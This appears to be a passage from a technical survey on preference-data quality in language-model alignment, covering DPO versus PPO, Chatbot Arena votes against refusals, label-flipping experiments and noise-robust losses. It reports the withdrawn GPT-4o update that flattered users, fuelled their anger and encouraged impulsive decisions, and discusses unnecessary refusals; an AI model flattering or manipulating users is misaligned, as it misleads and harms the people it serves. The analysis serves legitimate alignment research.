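The better starting model accounts for 16.4 points of the improvement, and the two filters together for another 24.0. The SFT model in the paper's final comparison had a safety rate of 52.1% and was probably the one tuned on safe answers. If so, SFT on safe answers added about 10 points, and DPO then added about 20 points with all the pairs and 44 with the filtered ones.

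Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, so every remaining pair had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. But the both-safe pairs were the ones that taught the model to be helpful, and without them its helpfulness score fell by more than 5 points. That score comes from a reward model and is relative to Beaver, another model trained for safety. A developer who cares about both safety and helpfulness would probably remove only the both-unsafe pairs.

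The same filters that helped DPO lowered PPO's safety rate, which was 99.5% with all the pairs, 92.6% without the both-unsafe pairs and 94.9% without either group. PPO's reward model only has to rank the answers, so the pairs that held DPO back were useful to PPO, at least for safety. Whether those pairs count as bad data therefore depends on the training method.

Xu and colleagues trace DPO's dependence on the starting model to answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose a model could give three answers, and the only pair in the data prefers the first to the second. The reference model gives each of these two a probability of 0.5. If the model in training gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

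$$L = \log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive value of $a$. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has zero loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty for diverging from the reference model rules out any answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

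SFT on safe answers from the same dataset reduces the problem by making the model's answers more like those in the pairs. Collecting new pairs from the model works better. Xu and colleagues generated new answers with the second starting model, labelled them with a reward model and trained on them with DPO. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, although helpfulness stayed low.

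Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, from the start used only safety pairs in which one answer was labelled safe and the other unsafe. They trained LLaMA-7B with SFT on general instructions, with no safety data, and then with DPO on a mix of general pairs and about 10,800 safety pairs. A larger Llama model judged whether answers to dangerous questions were harmful. On three sets of questions, DPO lowered the rate of harmful answers from 17.4% to 1.9%, from 57.9% to 12.6% and from 91.4% to 2.6%. The refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed below 3%.

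The safety improvement is due entirely to DPO, because the SFT stage contained nothing about safety. The effect was smaller on a second model, Qwen2, where the share of harmful responses fell from 17.4% to 7.3% on the first set and from 83.4% to 42.1% on the third. The SFT figure for the remaining set, 0.4%, looks like a misprint because it conflicts with the safety scores elsewhere in the paper.

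### Models that are already safe

Alpaca and the first Llama models gave harmful answers so often that almost any safety data could improve them. Developers now usually start from models that have already had extensive safety training. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven such models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, including Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. They aimed to make the models more helpful on sensitive questions without making them less safe.

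In their method, a model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, uses the result to improve its own answer, and is then trained on the improved answers with SFT. For comparison, they also trained the models with DPO on 6,000 HH-RLHF pairs. A judge model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's and picked the more harmful answer or declared a tie.

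Neither SFT nor DPO made much difference to harmlessness, although SFT had greatly changed Alpaca. Depending on the model, 91% to 100% of comparisons were ties after SFT on the improved answers, and 94.4% to 99.7% were ties after DPO on HH-RLHF.

The result for HH-RLHF alone doesn't show that the dataset's known faults were to blame, because the models had little room to improve on these prompts. According to a separate safety classifier, even the original Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, gave safe answers to 92.9% of the most severe prompts in one of the two test sets. Flawless data could have improved only the remaining 7% of its answers to those prompts.

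The DPO training was also light, with one pass over the pairs, 94 to 375 updates and a low learning rate. It still changed the models somewhat. The judge rated both Llama models' answers as more helpful after DPO, and those of Phi-4 and the larger Qwen model as less helpful. These changes seldom affected whether an answer was harmful.

The judge also declares a tie when both answers are equally harmful, so a tie doesn't prove that they were safe. On HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, Manoranjan and colleagues' Mistral 7B model, trained with their own method, complied with 38.8% of requests, while the larger Qwen model complied with 0.25%. Better data could still visibly lower Mistral's rate on a test like this, but Qwen's can hardly fall any further.

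A small effect on safety is therefore weak evidence of bad data unless the model had room to improve and different data changed its safety under the same training settings. DPO on HH-RLHF failed to make Alpaca safer, and that result meets both conditions, so the data is the likely cause, although the experiment doesn't show which feature of the data was at fault. The ties in the newer models and TÜLU 2's small safety gain from HH-RLHF don't meet both conditions.

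## Votes from chatbot users

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, lowered TÜLU 2's safety score far more than any other dataset it was trained on. About 20,000 preference pairs made from these votes cut the score by more than a quarter.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of that name has worked since April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two models with hidden names answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote.

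The voters are unpaid volunteers, and the site gives them no criteria. Chiang and colleagues reason that it would be hard to get so many people to apply one rubric consistently, and easier to have them pick the better of two answers. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, while all of HH-RLHF's labels came from 143 people. The team expects that most voters are hobbyists and researchers who enjoy testing new models. A moderation tool flagged 3% of the requests as unsafe. The paper assesses only how helpful the models are, and the team acknowledges that it overlooks safety.

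Most of the votes don't seem careless. Graduate students at Berkeley judged a sample of the same pairs of answers, spending three to five minutes on each pair and checking facts online. They agreed with the voters on 73 to 83% of the pairs and with each other on 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Agreement was probably easier than usual, because every pair matched an answer from GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, with one from a weaker model.

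The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. According to its *FAQ*, Arena shares conversations with model developers after removing identifying details and lets them test unreleased models under codenames. LMArena told visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained".

### What the votes did to TÜLU 2

Ivison and colleagues used two public releases of Arena votes in their comparison of 14 datasets. They removed ties. They also removed multi-turn conversations, because the conversations with the two chatbots diverge after the first answer and the vote covers the whole exchange.

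| Training | Pairs | Safety | Instructions | Reasoning | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 |
| DPO, 2023 votes | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| PPO, 2023 votes | 20,465 | 79.4 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| DPO, 2024 votes | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 51.5 |

Training on the votes raised instruction following by about 6.5 points, and only UltraFeedback raised it more. But safety fell so much that the two Arena datasets still produced the lowest average scores of the 14 datasets.

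The safety score is the mean of ToxiGen and XSTest, and it doesn't show which of the two fell. If the ToxiGen result stayed near its starting level of 98, XSTest must have dropped from 85.3 to about 36 with the 2023 votes and to about 18 with the 2024 votes. XSTest's score here is an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's refusals that were correct and $R$ is the share of unsafe prompts it refused. A model that never refused a safe prompt would score 18 if it refused only about 10% of the unsafe ones. If the model's answers also became more toxic, the fall in XSTest was smaller.

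The prompts may have caused some of the loss in safety. Ivison and colleagues also trained the model on parts of UltraFeedback, including 19,948 pairs with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Those pairs lowered safety by 4.3 points to 87.5, the lowest result for any of the nine parts they tested. A similar number of Arena pairs lowered it by 24.5 points, so the votes probably caused most of the loss.

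Training with PPO lowered safety about half as much as training with DPO on the same votes. The method may not be the only reason, because PPO also used a higher coefficient $\beta$ (0.05, compared with 0.01 for DPO) and made one pass through the data instead of three. The DPO settings alone can't explain the loss of safety, because none of the other 12 datasets lowered safety by more than 2.3 points with the same settings.

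### Why refusals lose votes

Movva and colleagues applied their method to the Arena data to find what voters prefer. Refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 points, so a refusal beats an answer of the same length only about 34% of the time. The two answers differed in this way in 16% of the pairs. Headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, and the answers differed in their use of this formatting in 45% of the pairs.

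In most of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had refused a toxic or sexual request and the other had complied, and voters almost always chose the answer that complied. Nearly all of these labels push the model away from refusing, whereas random voting errors would largely cancel out. Twenty thousand of these labels can therefore have a larger effect on a model than half a million comparisons from Reddit and StackExchange, which contain few refusals.

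Arena votes also follow simple rules unusually closely. The method's few features captured 93% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Arena voters and the HH-RLHF crowdworkers also had opposite views of refusals. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points.

The evidence on sexual content is less clear. Avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, even after the researchers accounted for refusals. But writing explicit content instead of refusing changed the win rate by only 1 point.

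This explanation for TÜLU 2's loss of safety is an inference, because Movva and colleagues analysed later releases of Arena votes than the ones used to train the model. Voters may also have disliked a common feature of refusals, such as a lecturing tone, rather than the refusals themselves.

The preference for headings and lists is less dangerous, though it can make a plain answer lose to a better-formatted one. Arena now adjusts its rankings for style but doesn't alter the votes, so a developer who trains on the votes still teaches the model to use more formatting.

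### Flipping 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether correcting the most affected labels would help. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, based on Llama 3.2, on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. On the safety questions, the model was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

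Random labels would have left the model's score close to 25%, so a score far below that means the model had learned a consistent rule that was wrong for these questions. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and performance on the other questions, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. The two releases they used originally held about 240,000 votes, so a small share of the labels had caused much of the problem.

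They measured this on a reward model and didn't use the corrected votes to train a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much of TÜLU 2's lost safety the same correction would restore. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

Swapping the labels assumes that the refusal was the better answer in all 1,000 pairs, which is debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model refused because the story implied harmful acts, and the other wrote it. Many people would consider this ordinary dark comedy and agree with the voter who chose the story. The case for refusing is much stronger in another example, a request for a story that hints at sex with a dog.

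The same 1,000 labels also affect which models appear to be best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings with those labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies also train on feedback from their own users, and this can go wrong even when users request nothing harmful. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

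OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. OpenAI first uses SFT and then reinforcement learning, with scores from several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

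OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the company thought the new signal based on that feedback had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The training used reinforcement learning, not DPO, so the episode isn't direct evidence of how such feedback would affect DPO. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer rather than comparing two.

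The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each of several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, "may have played a part". It had seen the memory feature make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports a test in which only the thumbs signal changed, so that signal's contribution to the flattery is unknown.

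OpenAI did not test the update for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI trained and approved the update using similar evidence, since its user trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. Such trials are unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoy.

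Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still planned to keep collecting feedback but to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Whether the votes record what users want

These votes can reasonably be defended, because people know what they wanted from their own prompts, and a company that overrules them may be imposing its own taste. Some of the refusals that lost votes were also probably unnecessary. The moderation tool flagged 3% of requests in the early Arena data, while 8.8% of the later pairs that Movva and colleagues studied included at least one explicit refusal. The samples differ, so this is only weak evidence that models refused more than they needed to.

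The choice between two answers also seems stable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. DPO uses only votes with a winner, so rising standards change the number of usable pairs but apparently not which model tends to win.

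A stable preference can still be a poor guide to when a model should refuse. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. When people rated how ethically appropriate the answers were, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation and the user's intent explained 0.04%, so people judged refusals about as harshly whether or not the user meant harm. In an experiment for *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers the model had made up than with refusals.

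A vote against a refusal is strong evidence that the user disliked it but very little evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the voter is also the person who made the request. If someone asks for a convincing scam email and gets one, the intended victim doesn't get to vote. Arena's labels can record what users want accurately and still be the wrong labels for teaching safety.

A developer can keep the votes on most subjects and judge the refusals separately. In *WildReward* (2026), a method for training reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, a language model separates justified refusals from false ones by checking first whether the chatbot refused and then whether the request was harmful. Only complaints about false refusals are useful training data. Softer refusals might also reduce the conflict. In the experiment for *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding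 an explanation when refusals were rare raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

### Filtering out careless voters

Some voters click without reading, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find them. Suppose a share $p$ of people would prefer answer A to answer B if they read both properly. Cai and Li assume that a given voter picks A with probability

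$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the voter's attentiveness. At $\eta = 1$ the voter judges like an attentive member of the public, and at $\eta = 0$ the voter tosses a coin.

The method for estimating a voter's attentiveness, $\eta$, takes the two answers from models of unequal strength. In one set-up, attentive voters prefer the stronger model 98% of the time. Over 50 votes, an attentive voter would pick it about 49 times, and a voter with $\eta = 0.2$ only about 30 times. A statistical algorithm estimates each voter's $\eta$ from these counts, without using the prompts or answers.

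Cai and Li kept the votes of the most attentive 80% of voters and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO. Its win rate against the untrained model was 67%, compared with 63% when they used all the votes. In their other three tests, the filter added between 1 and 6 points. It added nothing when the same model wrote both answers, because attentive and careless voters then produce the same counts.

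These experiments simulated voters, using a reward model for attentive choices and a coin toss for careless ones. The filter still needs to be tested on real people, whose careless choices can be less random.

The filter also can't correct the votes against refusals. In the formula, a low $\eta$ moves the result towards 50% but never past it. If refusals win 34.5% of all votes and the average attentiveness is 0.8, fully attentive voters would choose them only about 31% of the time, assuming careless voters would have the same tastes if they paid attention. Removing the careless voters would then strengthen the preference against refusals.

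## Experiments that add wrong labels on purpose

Careless voters add random errors, which in real data are mixed with other faults. To study the random errors separately, researchers start with labels they trust, swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of the pairs, and retrain the model. That share is the flip rate, written $e$ below.

### What flips do to DPO and to SFT

In DPO, swapping the answers reverses the direction in which a pair pushes the model. Write $g$ for the push from a correct label, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, so the average push from a pair that is flipped with probability $e$ is

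$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[(1-e)\,g - e\,g\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(1-2e)\,g.$$

Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 80% of the signal, because each wrong label also cancels a right one. Flipping 40% leaves 20%, and flipping 50% leaves none.

Most datasets already contain some wrong labels before an experiment adds more. If a random share $n$ of the original labels is wrong and the experiment flips a random share $e$ of all labels, the remaining signal is $(1-2n)(1-2e)$. For example, flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset where 25% are already wrong leaves 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the signal. The flips remove 40% of the signal the dataset had, whether or not it was clean to begin with.

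The pairs' weights change as training goes on. Suppose the clean labels are certain, as when everyone would prefer blotting to bleach. The average loss for a pair with margin $m$ is then

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, which means

$$\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the best difference in log-ratios is about 22 nats (natural-log units) at 10% flips and about 4 nats at 40%. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one therefore rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion in the first case and 58 in the second. Without flips, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the difference grows. Random flips below 50% thus weaken the ideal model's preference for the right answer but don't reverse it.

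This calculation assumes that the same pair appears many times in training, sometimes with the wrong label. In practice each pair has one label, so errors cancel only across pairs that the model treats as similar. A model that trains long enough to memorise individual pairs can also memorise their wrong labels.

For SFT on the answers marked as chosen, the average push is

$$(1-e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - e\,g.$$

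If the answers are "Blot it, then rinse" and "Dab it, then rinse", $g$ is small, so flipping 40% of the labels has little effect on SFT. DPO learns only from $g$, so the same flips remove 80% of its signal from this pair. With the bleach pair, the flips do harm SFT, because 40% of its examples would recommend bleach. The experiments below flip labels only for DPO or reward models, so they don't test the result for SFT.

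### Random noise and systematic error

Suppose 10,000 labels out of 100,000 are wrong. If they are spread at random, DPO keeps 80% of its signal on every subject. Now suppose the wrong labels are exactly the dataset's 10,000 medical pairs, because voters always preferred a confident guess to a cautious answer. The factor $1-2e$ is then −1 for medicine and 1 for every other subject. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the model learns to guess confidently on medical questions.

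More data helps with random errors, which average out, but it makes systematic errors worse because the model gets more evidence for the wrong rule. The Arena votes against refusals are an example of systematic error.

People make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so many errors are neither completely random nor systematic. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) distinguish mislabelled pairs, where every label has the same chance of being flipped, from uncertain pairs, where the chance approaches 50% as the answers become equally good. In both cases the better answer is still chosen more often than not, so these errors weaken learning but don't change which answers the model learns to prefer.

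### How much flipping DPO tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested flip rates from 5 to 50% on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from HH-RLHF. They used T5-Large, a small model with 770 million parameters. After SFT, the model generated eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to supply the correct labels and to compare the model's answers before and after DPO.

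At flip rates below 30%, another 10 percentage points of flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still helped slightly at 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but at 50% it made the model worse than SFT alone. At that rate, correct and flipped labels cancel out on average, but individual batches still push the model in random directions, which probably made it worse.

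Gao and colleagues also tried errors that depend on the gap between the two answers, and errors from a reward model whose scores were slightly off. All three kinds of error did similar harm at equal rates. None of them systematically favoured a particular trait, so the result doesn't extend to errors that do.

The theory in Im and Li's paper helps explain why the damage appears only at high flip rates. It models prompts as points in the network's internal representation, in two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are well separated, the model's error stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. The gap between 50% and the flip rate where errors start to rise shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples makes this gap about eight times smaller. If the clusters overlap, errors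 appear at lower flip rates. The paper's tests with Llama-3.1-8B used short statements with two opposite answers, a much simpler problem than ranking chatbot replies.

Flipped labels can also do damage at low rates. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 12,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and measured its win rate against the SFT model. The second column below shows the predicted win rate if the model's lead over 50% shrinks in proportion to the signal, by the factor $1-2e$.

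| Flip rate | Predicted, round 1 | Measured, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.6 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 46.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The prediction is within a point of the measured score with up to 50% of the labels flipped. One likely reason is that light training (a single pass, a low learning rate and 1,500 updates) kept the model close to its starting point, where the formula holds. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, DPO probably had more signal than it needed, so losing some had little effect.

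For the second and third rounds, the model wrote new answers, a reward model labelled them, and Fu and Xue flipped labels at the same rate. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference model. With clean labels the win rate kept rising, but with 10% flips it fell in the third round. DPO measures change from the reference model, so once that model contains errors, the loss no longer penalizes the new model for keeping them.

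### Why reward models seem to tolerate more

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* describes preference datasets as "extremely noise invariant", based on reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters trained on four datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The models kept 92 to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and on Arena votes, 85 to 94% on SafeRLHF and 79 to 93% on HH-RLHF.

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that was right on 70% of HH-RLHF pairs and kept 79% of that accuracy would be right on about 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79% was the worst result, and most of the models did much better.

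The reward models in the paper also became less confident as the flip rate rose. The probability they gave to the better answer moved towards 50% but mostly stayed above it. The formula for the ideal margin predicts this, since with 30% flips the best possible prediction is 70%. Accuracy hardly reflects the change because it counts a 70% prediction and a 99% prediction as equally correct. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels even reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model was overconfident.

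In DPO, the size of the margin matters as well as its sign, because the size determines how much the model's behaviour changes. A reward model trained with 30% of its labels flipped may still rank most answers correctly, while a chatbot trained by DPO on the same labels changes less than its developer wanted. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF and on the Arena votes lost confidence faster than the others when labels were flipped. The paper suggests that HH-RLHF's original labels may already have been noisier.

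### Filters and corrected losses

Gao and colleagues found that raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, didn't help and sometimes hurt, presumably because it limits the effect of correct labels as well as wrong ones.

Filtering worked for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues removed pairs in which the reward model gave the two answers similar scores. When errors were concentrated in these close pairs, filtering improved the results even though it removed over half of the data. This fits the result from SHP's cooking forum, where dropping close votes improved predictions. Filtering couldn't lower the rate of completely random flips, which are as common among clear cases as among close ones, and a very strict filter left too little data. The filter also used the same reward model that had supplied the correct labels, and a developer would have only an imperfect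 substitute for it.

If the flip rate is known, a corrected loss can cancel the average effect of the flips without removing any pairs. In Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, the loss for each pair is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e},$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss for the label as recorded and $L'$ is the loss with the answers swapped. Let $L_c$ be the loss for the correct label and $L_r$ the loss for its reverse. Averaged over correct and flipped records, the numerator is

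$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_c - eL_r\big] + e\big[(1-e)L_r - eL_c\big] = (1-2e)\,L_c.$$

Dividing by $1-2e$ gives the loss on clean data.

The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to each pair's weight in the gradient. With 40% of labels flipped ($e = 0.4$), the starting weight rises from 0.5 to 2.5, which exactly offsets the loss of 80% of the signal. Wrongly labeled pairs also get five times the weight, so the gradient is right on average but individual steps are noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10% flips and 25 at 40%.

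In a test of the method, GPT-2 large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the reviews were, from 0 to 1. Plain DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped ones, while the corrected loss scored 0.99 with flipped labels. An older method, conservative DPO, adds $eL'$ where the corrected loss subtracts it, which makes the model more cautious. It scored 0.83 with flipped labels, lower than plain DPO. The task was easy because it had a single simple goal and no pairs in which the answers were nearly equal.

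The true error rate in HH-RLHF is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10 to 40% and got the best results with 10%. With Llama-2-7B, plain DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 45.8% over the SFT model, and the corrected loss improved it by 51.2%. The gain is worthwhile but far short of the full recovery on film reviews.

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose a developer sets $e$ to 10%, but 90% of the labels about refusals are wrong. The wrong labels multiply the signal for those pairs by −0.8, and the correction multiplies the result by 1.25, so the model learns the wrong preference about refusals at full strength.

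### Detecting the flipped pairs during training

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied ones without needing a known error rate. It trains with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of the run and then compares each pair's margin with a running average. A margin far above average counts as evidence that the label is correct. A margin far below average suggests a flip, so the method gives more weight to a reversed loss for that pair. It treats pairs with margins near the average as ties.

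They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels flipped. A reward model then compared its answers to 80 prompts with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped data. These are the win rates for PLC-DPO and three of the rival methods:

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a length penalty | 54.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr.DPO, which reweights pairs by reliability | 53.1 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
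| ROPO, a noise-aware loss with filtering | 58.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 80 prompts, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so PLC-DPO's apparent improvement at 20% is probably due to chance. The declines in the first two rows are too large to explain that way. The paper calls the method in the first row rDPO, a name that other papers use for the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, but the work it cites for the method is about answer length. The row is therefore not evidence of how well the corrected loss handles flipped labels.

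Two further experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model, include plain DPO trained on flipped labels, which the earlier comparison lacks. When both methods trained on Nectar data, PLC-DPO's win rate against plain DPO was 50.0% with clean labels and 72.3% with 30% of the labels flipped. On the ORPO mixture, its win rate rose from 50.9% with clean labels to 69.5% with flipped ones.

It is less clear that PLC-DPO works by finding the flipped pairs. In one test with 20% flips, it gave a flipped pair a higher flip weight than an untouched pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, where the researchers flipped what they call hard pairs, the figure was only 29% at a flip rate of 5% and 49% at 20%. At the 5% rate, the method also treated 26% of all pairs as most likely flipped, though some of those probably had wrong labels to begin with. PLC-DPO also beat plain DPO on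 the original UltraFeedback labels. Part of its advantage may come from limiting extreme margins, regardless of which labels are wrong.

On HH-RLHF with no added flips, PLC-DPO won an average of 56.5% of comparisons with plain DPO. Cho and colleagues tested the models during training and found that all of them eventually got worse, though the PLC-DPO models did so later than the others. They attribute this to the answers in the dataset, which were worse than those the SFT model already wrote, a problem that correcting the labels can't solve.

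The method is also unlikely to correct a systematic error, because it judges labels by the preferences the model has learned so far. If most labels reward confident guesses, the model learns to prefer them, and the few labels that favour a cautious answer start to look flipped. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model and its reference model share systematic errors.

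Better handling of noise has so far brought modest gains in safety. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model while leaving out labels that contradict those of similar answers. They used the SafeRLHF dataset, by default with 20% of the labels flipped, and then trained chatbots by reinforcement learning for 20 steps. On 2,000 adversarial prompts built from HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% when the reward model had used all the labels. For LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 96.5% and 95.3%. They report no results for a chatbot trained on clean labels, so it is unknown how much of the damage the method repaired.

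### How noisy the real datasets are

The same paper estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |

If almost 48% of SHP's labels were randomly wrong, DPO would keep less than 5% of its signal and need about 500 times as many pairs as with clean labels. The 48% estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions contradict it. The researchers' reward models are small networks on top of fixed embeddings, and the classifier behind the estimate was apparently of the same kind. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels, so an estimate near 50% may mean that this classifier couldn't predict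 the labels, not that they were wrong.

The classifier also seems to have evaluated each answer separately, since the table lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs. But whether an answer was chosen depends on the other answer in its pair. In SHP, the same comment can be preferred to a weak comment and rejected in favor of a stronger one, and both labels can be correct.

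Suppose every answer has a known quality, pairs are random, and the better answer always wins. An answer that is better than a share $q$ of all answers then wins with probability $q$. A perfect judge of quality who sees only that answer can predict the label with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$, which averages 75% over all answers. The judge would therefore disagree with 25% of the labels on average, even though all the labels are correct.

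HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF avoid this problem because their answers have individual ratings. Pan, Yang and colleagues turned these into labels by checking whether each rating was above a threshold, which a classifier can reasonably predict from a single answer. The contrast between 4% and 48% therefore reflects the kind of label as well as its quality. The low figures also don't apply to preference pairs. Cho and colleagues found that 22.9% of the labels on UltraFeedback pairs conflicted with an independent reward model's scores, almost four times the rate in the table.

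For SHP, the accuracy of models that compare both answers gives a better limit on the error rate. If a random share $e$ of the labels is wrong, even a model that always picks the right answer can match only $1-e$ of them. With 47.77% errors, accuracy could not exceed about 52%. The Stanford group's model correctly predicted 72 to 73% of the votes, so random errors can affect at most about 28% of the labels it was tested on. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 32% for HH-RLHF, where Song and colleagues' DPO model matched 68.45% of the test labels.

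These are upper limits, because the models also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues report that reward models disagree with SHP's labels 26.3% of the time, and they attribute this to errors by the reward models, not the voters. At the limit of 28%, DPO would still keep 44% of its signal and need about five times as many pairs as with clean labels, which is a large increase but far below the factor of 500.

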